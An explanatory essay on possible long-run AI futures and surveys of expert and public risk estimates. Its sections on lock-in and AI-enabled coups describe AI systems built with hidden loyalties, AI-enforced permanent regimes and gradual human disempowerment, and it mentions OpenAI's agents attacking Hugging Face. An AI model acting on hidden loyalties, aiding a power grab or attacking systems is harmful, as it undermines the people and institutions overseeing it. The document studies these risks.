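Paradise and extinction are only two of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on a forecasting site, 245 forecasters put more than half of the probability on two worlds between those extremes, with 29.9 per cent for Futurama and 26.3 per cent for AI-Dystopia. They gave Singularia, the paradise, 18.3 per cent. The question stays open until 2050, so nobody knows yet how accurate these forecasts are.

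Futurama and AI-Dystopia have nearly the same technology but differ in who controls it and who gains from it. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. People already disagree in this way about the present, in which billions have escaped poverty but great inequality remains. When a reader asked about a world where everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it could belong to any of three worlds, depending on whether you regard such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

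Another reader wanted to add a sixth world, which changes fast in a complex mixture of good and bad ways. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a commenter objected that choosing examples far apart makes the worlds look more separate than they are. Aaronson and Barak had said they were describing extreme cases, and that humanity might end up in a mixture of them or move from one world to another.

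"Five Worlds of AI" is most useful for showing that the same policy can be good in one world and bad in another. It recommends antitrust and open-science rules to prevent AI-Dystopia, so that no company or government has all the power. But if the world is heading for Paperclipalypse, in which AI wipes out humanity, open science lets more people build a deadly system.

### Who gains when work loses its value

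If AI made the American economy ten times as large but cut workers' share of income from 60 per cent to 5, their total pay would fall from 60 dollars to 50 for every 100 dollars of income today. The income of people who own land, companies and machines would rise from 40 dollars to 950. A 10 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 95 dollars, and giving that to workers would leave them with more than twice what they started with. So AI could easily make everyone richer, provided the owners can be made to pay the tax.

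The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) that the gains from technology don't spread automatically. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output grew but most workers' pay hardly rose, and many worked long hours in terrible conditions. Pay improved later, partly because new technology created new tasks for workers and partly because workers gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson think people can choose which technology to develop, and should favour kinds that make workers more useful over kinds that replace them.

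Another economist, David Autor, suggests in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI itself could spread the gains by helping people with moderate training, such as nurses, do work that now requires a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer. These workers would earn more, and the services would become cheaper. Autor presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. The idea also applies better to current AI than to advanced AI, which by definition could do both the nurse's thinking and the doctor's.

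Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives a reason to doubt that British history will repeat itself. He accepts that AI may bring superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but also examines the risk that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, which he treats as unlikely but very bad. Earlier machines didn't automate thinking across the whole economy, and fewer of them mattered so much to national security. British workers could strike because the factories needed them, but gradual disempowerment would take that power away.

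Evidence on how current AI affects workers is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied Danish employment records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in the occupations they examined. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Both findings could be right, since a company can keep its current staff and hire fewer beginners. We can't infer from either one who would own AI that could replace nearly all workers.

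Inequality in the 2040s would be a long-run harm only if it lasted, and great fortunes have rarely lasted many centuries. Heirs squander them, governments tax them, and wars and new industries wipe them out, though AI might weaken those forces.

### How a passing harm could become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (roughly what we have called advanced AI) would make very long lock-in technically possible. People could preserve a detailed statement of their values and build institutions that would probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. MacAskill, who works at the research organisation Forethought, explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how a dominant government could do this:

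1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI control of the police and army, or builds robot police and soldiers that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. It restarts the original from time to time and has it check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He also points out that rulers might no longer die. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design new people or digital minds to approve of it.

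A permanent AI-backed tyranny would require reliable alignment, because a dictator can't count on an AI whose goals engineers can't control. Solving the technical problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also remove an obstacle to that tyranny.

A regime can become permanent gradually, but only if its risk of losing power keeps shrinking. One that is safe for ten years might use them to make itself safe for the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty, 2.5 per cent in the next forty, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81 per cent. If the risk instead stays at 10 per cent in every period, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it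 will eventually fall.

No regime has ever made its rule permanent. MacAskill replies that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. He expects the usual causes of change to weaken as rulers live longer, inventors run out of major discoveries and one power dominates the rest. Each of these could happen, but a permanent regime would have to overcome all the usual causes of change, as well as quarrels among its own leaders, so a long tyranny seems more likely than one that never ends. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That may rule out a permanent tyranny, but a billion years is as long as Bostrom assumed the Earth would stay habitable.

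Lock-in can also preserve good things. MacAskill thinks the American founders may end up shaping the very distant future if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal values into lasting institutions. Someone who cares about democracy might consider it reckless to leave open a path back to fascism. But a locked-in constitution would also preserve its authors' mistakes.

### Taking power without an army of people

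In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed, partly because soldiers wouldn't attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what could happen once plotters no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A company executive could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful models among several institutions.

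These precautions are sensible, but an AI that sometimes refuses orders, as the first requires, is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong. The authorities need a system that will refuse an illegal order from a president but still let engineers switch it off, even though those engineers may work for the president.

A coup in one country would leave other countries to oppose it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead might overcome its rivals without a war. It could outgrow them by claiming resources elsewhere in the solar system, where there is about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. This is speculative, since rivals would see the factories going up and could attack them, but it shows how a lead of a few years might become a lasting one.

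MacAskill thinks it unlikely that a world dictator would save us by later giving up power or changing his mind. The people who win struggles for power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

### Surviving with a fraction of the value

People might avoid extinction and tyranny but still achieve only a small part of the value they could have. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which means how good the future is if people survive. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. He says these figures are close to his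 own views.

- As things stand: 0.8 × 10% = 8%
- With certain survival: 1 × 10% = 10%
- With the best feasible future if people survive: 0.8 × 100% = 80%

Guaranteeing survival would add 2 points, while perfect flourishing would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival. But these sums don't account for how hard either change would be to achieve. MacAskill accepts that nobody yet knows how much people can do to improve the quality of the distant future, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view.

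*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went better than in 9,999 out of 10,000 possible futures. A future has 10 per cent of the best feasible future's value if it is as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any time. All of them are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and there is no war or environmental destruction. On their view, if this future had only 10 per cent of the value of the best possible one, we should give it up for an 11 per cent chance of the best one and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't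 intuitively obvious.

Life could still be good in a future with a low score. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could be wildly better than today. A low score also doesn't mean that AI has done harm. The missing 90 per cent counts against AI only if people would have reached something better without it, for instance if AI let an early government make the wrong laws permanent.

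### Why the target might be narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that one serious flaw can take away much of the value of an otherwise excellent world, and that the people living in it may not notice. Slavery seemed normal to many people who lived with it, as factory farming does to many people today. A future society could treat conscious digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences, or let whoever reaches other star systems first own them, and its citizens might still be content.

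Their model multiplies separate factors together. If the value of the future depends on five things, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each reaches 70 per cent of its best level, then:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

If a future's value is the product of five factors, a future that scores 70 per cent on each gets only 17 per cent of the possible value. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 out of a possible 1. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48.

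The answer depends heavily on multiplying the five scores. Averaging them would give 70 per cent. In an intermediate case, where a complete failure on one factor destroyed only half of the value, each score of 70 per cent would reduce the remaining value by 15 per cent, leaving about 44 per cent overall.

The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get other things right. Suppose a society has an equal chance of scoring 100 per cent on all five factors or 40 per cent on all of them. The average score on each factor is still 70 per cent, but the average value is about 51 per cent, because the society achieves full value half the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill give good reasons to think that one flaw can remove much of a future's value, but the model doesn't show how much value flaws usually remove.

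### If value has a ceiling

Some people think the value of the future grows in proportion to its size, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. On this view, only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the possible value. The view also implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people would consider that a reason to reject the view.

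The natural alternative is that value has an upper limit, and that a good enough civilisation gets close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that such a limit often doesn't make a near-best future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains countless other civilisations, humanity adds so little to the total that the value of its contribution still grows almost in proportion to its size. To make a near-best future easy to reach, the limit therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

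Much still depends on how the view combines goods with harms. For example, x units of good might have a value of 1 − 2^(−x), where one unit is a common-sense utopia around one star. One unit then has half of the maximum value, and ten units have 99.9 per cent of it. We can apply the formula to goods and harms separately and subtract one result from the other, or we can subtract the harms from the goods first and apply the formula to what remains.

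| Future | Limit on goods and harms separately | Limit on the net total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of harm | 50% | 99.8% |
| 5 units of good, no harm | 97% | 97% |

If good and bad have separate limits, one unit of harm lowers a future's value by half of the maximum, however much good there is. A civilisation spread over every reachable galaxy would lose that much if it contained a single star system's worth of misery. If the limit applies to the net total instead, a near-best future is easy to reach, but this view has an odd implication. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness cancel out, so adding one happy star system would raise the future's value from zero to half of the maximum.

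Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a near-best future is hard to reach on most plausible views. They show that it is surprisingly difficult to construct a view on which it is easy to reach without strange results. But the views they call demanding have very different requirements. If value grows with size, a near-best future requires filling billions of galaxies in almost exactly the right way. If the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things have separate limits, it requires getting rid of nearly all serious suffering, which is also very hard, but which most people already want. The argument also doesn't cover views on which some futures can't be compared on a single scale.

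### One future, several verdicts

People who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about whether the outcome is good, because they disagree about ethics. For example, they might judge differently a future in which AI runs the world well and everyone lives in constant pleasure but decides nothing important. Gradual disempowerment could lead to this future if the AI systems kept treating people well.

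Hedonists, who think only good and bad experiences matter for wellbeing, should regard this future as close to ideal. People who also value friendship, knowledge and achievement for their own sake might think it has lost almost everything of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar world full of "happiness machines". A third theory holds that people are well off when they get what they want, and what it implies about this future depends on where their wants come from. If the AI has designed people to want exactly what it gives them, they are completely satisfied, though many of us would think that designing their wants was cheating.

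The theories disagree even more about futures with vast numbers of digital minds, because they can differ about whether the total is positive or negative. One example is a future with ten billion humans, each with a wellbeing of 100, and ten trillion digital workers, each with a wellbeing of 1. The workers slightly enjoy their short lives, and their owners delete each one when it finishes its task.

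| Way of judging | Humans alone | Humans and digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 1 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Total wellbeing above a level of 5 per life | 0.95 trillion | −39 trillion |
| Average wellbeing | 100 | 1.1 |
| Total, if digital workers feel nothing | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

The workers make the future eleven times as good if we add up all wellbeing, but turn it into a disaster if a life improves the world only when its wellbeing is above some level, here 5. If the workers feel nothing, they add no value of their own. Someone who thinks it is wrong to own a conscious being would object even if every worker were delighted with its life. A person-affecting view like the one Bostrom used would not count the workers' wellbeing, because none of them exists yet.

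Giving digital minds full rights is risky too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that digital minds could multiply until they made up most of the voters. That could be a great loss for anyone who thinks human values are especially important. But for one reader of *Five Worlds of AI*, a future of joyful AIs without any humans could still count as Singularia, because he doesn't feel particularly tied to his own species.

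People who are unsure which ethical theory is right might average the theories' verdicts. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this with three theories that they treat as equally likely. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one theory, which sets no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on the other two. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be better than an even chance of the best future or extinction. But this average assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that the gap is far larger on the theory without an upper limit, in which case that theory can outweigh the other two and make the gamble look better.

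MacAskill's practical answer is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with many different moral views can flourish, and society makes its biggest decisions slowly and thoughtfully. That would let people put off choosing between the theories, but somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling the question first. Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might become a tyranny.

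## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

People can estimate the chance of a good outcome without agreeing on a theory of value, and AI researchers have done so in surveys since 2012. Most think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, but many of the same people put the chance of disaster at 5 or 10 per cent. Other groups have given very different figures, partly because they answered different questions.

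### A question with five answers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom first used the question in a survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times, adopted it with small changes. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) lists these as "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

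In most polls people pick a single answer, which hides how sure they are. Suppose 100 researchers all think good and bad outcomes are equally likely. In another group of 100, half are certain of a good outcome and half are certain of a bad one. Both groups give a good outcome an average probability of 50 per cent, though only people in the first are unsure. Pollsters need each person's own probabilities to tell the two groups apart.

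Variance gives an exact measure of the difference. Someone who gives an event a probability of p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and zero for anyone who is certain. All the variation comes from individual uncertainty in the group of unsure researchers and from disagreement in the divided group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty and disagreement each made up about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI, so experts disagree a great deal, but a typical expert is also unsure.

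The five answers leave out some important distinctions. Someone who expects people to be rich, healthy and permanently unfree must pick one answer, and may well pick "on balance good". "Neutral" covers both a world that AI hardly changes and one in which enormous goods and harms cancel out. The question also doesn't specify a baseline, so one respondent may compare the future with today and another with a world that never built AI.

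### Researchers' answers from 2012 to 2023

The table shows results from three surveys. Medians don't have to add up to 100 per cent, and the 2022 averages are slightly off that total because of rounding.

| Survey | Figure | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Average | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
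| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Average | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |

In both surveys that reported averages, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined average probability of 31 per cent. That doesn't show that opinion stayed the same for ten years, because Müller and Bostrom had only 170 respondents and recruited many of them at specialist conferences. The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare with each other. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 per cent. But the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 per cent chance rose from 3 to 9 per cent.

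The 2023 round was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Of those who answered the five-way question, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

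Grace and colleagues also found that 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That includes anyone who put even 1 per cent on each, so the figures with a threshold are more informative. For example, 38 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10 per cent or more, which rules out the uniformly good view because that view requires at least a 95 per cent chance that AI makes the future better. Many others must have ruled it out through the probability they put on "on balance bad" and "neutral" outcomes.

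The uniformly bad view is rarer still. At most 32 per cent of respondents were pessimists, and 41 per cent of those pessimists gave extremely good outcomes a probability below 5 per cent. Leaving aside anyone exactly between optimism and pessimism, at most 13 per cent of the researchers could therefore hold this view. Most researchers seem to have mixed expectations, giving both good and bad outcomes a substantial probability.

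Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, even though they brought forward their estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible from 2060 to 2047. Either they had become more confident in safety work or the larger 2023 sample included less worried people, although Grace and colleagues say respondents from the newly added venues held similar opinions to the rest.

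### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The most widely quoted result comes from a separate question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier.

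The median doubled in one year, but that need not mean many people changed their minds. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who got this question answered 10 per cent or more. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51 per cent did. Because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, this small shift was enough to move the median from one to the other. The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The doubling is easier to dismiss than the finding that a quarter of the researchers gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

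Despite these worries, respondents were divided over which pace of AI progress they preferred. When asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Of the respondents, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely worried about false information, such as deepfakes, compared with fewer than half for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

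The researchers gave these answers nineteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report of the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expect AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4 per cent a somewhat bad one and 9.7 per cent an extremely bad one. The difference between this 48.5 per cent and the 68 per cent of 2023 does not establish that optimism has collapsed, because the earlier figure includes everyone who leaned even slightly towards good outcomes, and the margin of error for 103 people is about ten points even if the sample were random.

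### Better overall, with worse relationships

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel considered how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results:

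| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect people to get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

This is some of the best evidence that people expect both good and bad effects within the same future. Among the experts, the share who expect a positive effect overall and the share who expect worse relationships add up to 125.9 per cent. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must expect both. They seem to think the benefits of AI will outweigh real damage to something most people care about deeply.

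In a later round the panel considered AI's benefits. If AI advances rapidly, the forecasters expect over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people can't yet eradicate, and life expectancy ten years higher. The title, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, describes the same kind of mixed outcome. None of these answers is a forecast for the long run. People could become worse at friendship for 20 years and then recover, or a country could benefit from AI for 20 years before a disaster.

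The public's pessimism doesn't seem to come from expecting more disasters. On the same panel in May and June, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 35 per cent for the median member of the public. The public also tends to expect slower progress than the experts do. Perhaps many people doubt that the benefits will reach them.

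Other polls found much more pessimism. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The experts' figure is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's, while the public's is less than half as high. People who agree to answer questions about AI repeatedly may like it more than other people do. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, and 17 per cent thought extinction "almost certain". Politico took the poll during a burst of public warnings from people in the industry. It is also unclear what probability respondents meant by "moderate". Even someone who isn't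 alarmed might use the word for a 2 per cent risk, because everyone's life is at stake.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The Institute's panel has also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Greek site Insider.gr, in its version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the median expert puts the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, while the figures for superforecasters are 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent.

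The forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
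|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2 per cent, roughly 30 per cent of the total. That puts the total near 7 per cent, and other causes again account for about 5. These calculations are rough because medians don't add and divide exactly. But if these experts thought rapid progress would protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, the figure for other causes should be lower with rapid progress than with slow, and it is about the same. They seem to expect AI to raise total risk this century. They weren't forecasting later centuries, when most of the protection that optimists hope for would come.

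The panel's experts also think that if progress is rapid, there is roughly a one in four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### Who answers

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 invitees to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the average 34 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher average among an audience at Harvard, who gave 50.5 per cent before the event on a question adapted from AI Impacts.

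| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.4% |
| Experts on the same panel, 2026 | The same | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
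| Harvard audience | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% |

The death of a tenth of humanity gets the lowest estimates, even though it should be more likely than the death of everyone. One reason is that people could lose all their power without anybody dying. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said such a future might not be bad. So we can't treat the 25 per cent as the chance of a bad future.

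Self-selection probably explains more. People go to a public event about AI risk because the risk interests them, and few build a career on a danger they consider negligible. The same pattern appeared in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, where participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 24 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers.

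Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. In a 2026 series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviewees are worth listening to because they know the systems well, but their colleagues' views can't be inferred from a sample of twelve volunteers.

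AI Impacts took more care with its sample. It described the subject to researchers in broad terms, without mentioning risk, and usually offered money for completing the survey ($50 in the last stage of the 2022 round). Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But that check covered only traits visible from outside, so it couldn't show whether researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond. In December 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10 per cent. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

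Suppose researchers who put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. By a rough calculation, they would then make up about 34 per cent of all the researchers, rather than the 51 per cent found among respondents. For their share of all the researchers to be as low as 10 per cent, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond.

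### What the wording does

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9 per cent on the five-way question. Those who were also asked the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment gave that an average of 16.2 per cent. If extinction and severe disempowerment count as extremely bad, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, and if anything higher, because only the five-way question is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. The most likely explanation is that people who must divide 100 per cent among five answers have less left for the worst one than people who consider extinction alone.

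The effect is even larger for questions about timing. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that they would do so at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart.

Wording affects the public's answers most. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction this century and got a median of 5 per cent. When it asked for the answer as odds, with different examples, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. People whose answers can change that much don't have a settled opinion for a poll to measure. Experts think about AI more often, but they probably have some of the same trouble with tiny probabilities.

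Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to AI Impacts' question about extinction because, they say, asking people for the probability of a catastrophe encourages them to take it seriously. A study mentioned in Portfolio gives this some support. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. But both results can be right, since a researcher may think extinction is a real possibility and still be more concerned about something else. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Much of the criticism does not apply to the survey's five-way question, which offers extremely good outcomes as well as extinction.

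Comparing estimates of "catastrophic" risk can also mislead, because studies define the word differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI in late 2025. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a figure of 0.3 per cent, but the Institute's definition requires around 800 million deaths, whereas the 2026 study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic.

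*Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Institute's panel, reported some forecasts as the probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress. Panellists had in fact judged which scenario would come closest to reality, and a scenario can come closest without coming true. A reader noticed the error, and the Institute agreed to correct the report.

### How good the forecasters are

Nobody has a track record of predicting the long-run effects of advanced AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly soon, and AI researchers' expertise in AI doesn't necessarily make them good at prediction. It also won't be possible to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their catastrophe forecasts any time soon. If there is no catastrophe by the end of 2030, that will be hardly any evidence that someone who gave it a 0.1 per cent chance was a better forecaster than someone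 who gave it 0.3 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the accuracy of shorter-term forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. By the middle of 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had done equally well overall on these. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 2.1 per cent, while the experts' was 12 per cent, and the two groups' equal accuracy on the shorter-term questions gives no reason to prefer either figure. In a separate, earlier project, the Institute paired worried and sceptical forecasters to find out where they disagreed.

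Recent forecasts seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecast in all three groups was between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

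In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the mathematical Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave about 81 per cent or above and another quarter gave 30 per cent or below. If OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem stands, the forecast event happened within about a year. That would count against the experts who gave 30 per cent or below, though one early success can't prove a 60 per cent forecast wrong.

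The panel puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent overall, and at 10 per cent if AI progresses rapidly. If it has underestimated the speed of AI, these forecasts imply that the overall figure should move towards 10 per cent. Its forecasts for lifespan and wealth would also rise.

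## What evidence could settle the question

The median estimates in these surveys differ by a factor of twenty, and discussion has changed few forecasters' minds. New evidence could bring forecasters closer together, but only if they had predicted different results. Yudkowsky and most optimists expect AI to get better at mathematics, so none of them will have much reason to revise their views when it does.

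### How an observation changes a forecast

The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if one view is true than if another is. A wet pavement is good evidence of overnight rain, unless somebody hoses the street every morning. In that case the pavement would be wet whether or not it rained, so the ratio is close to one and the wet pavement is almost no evidence of rain.

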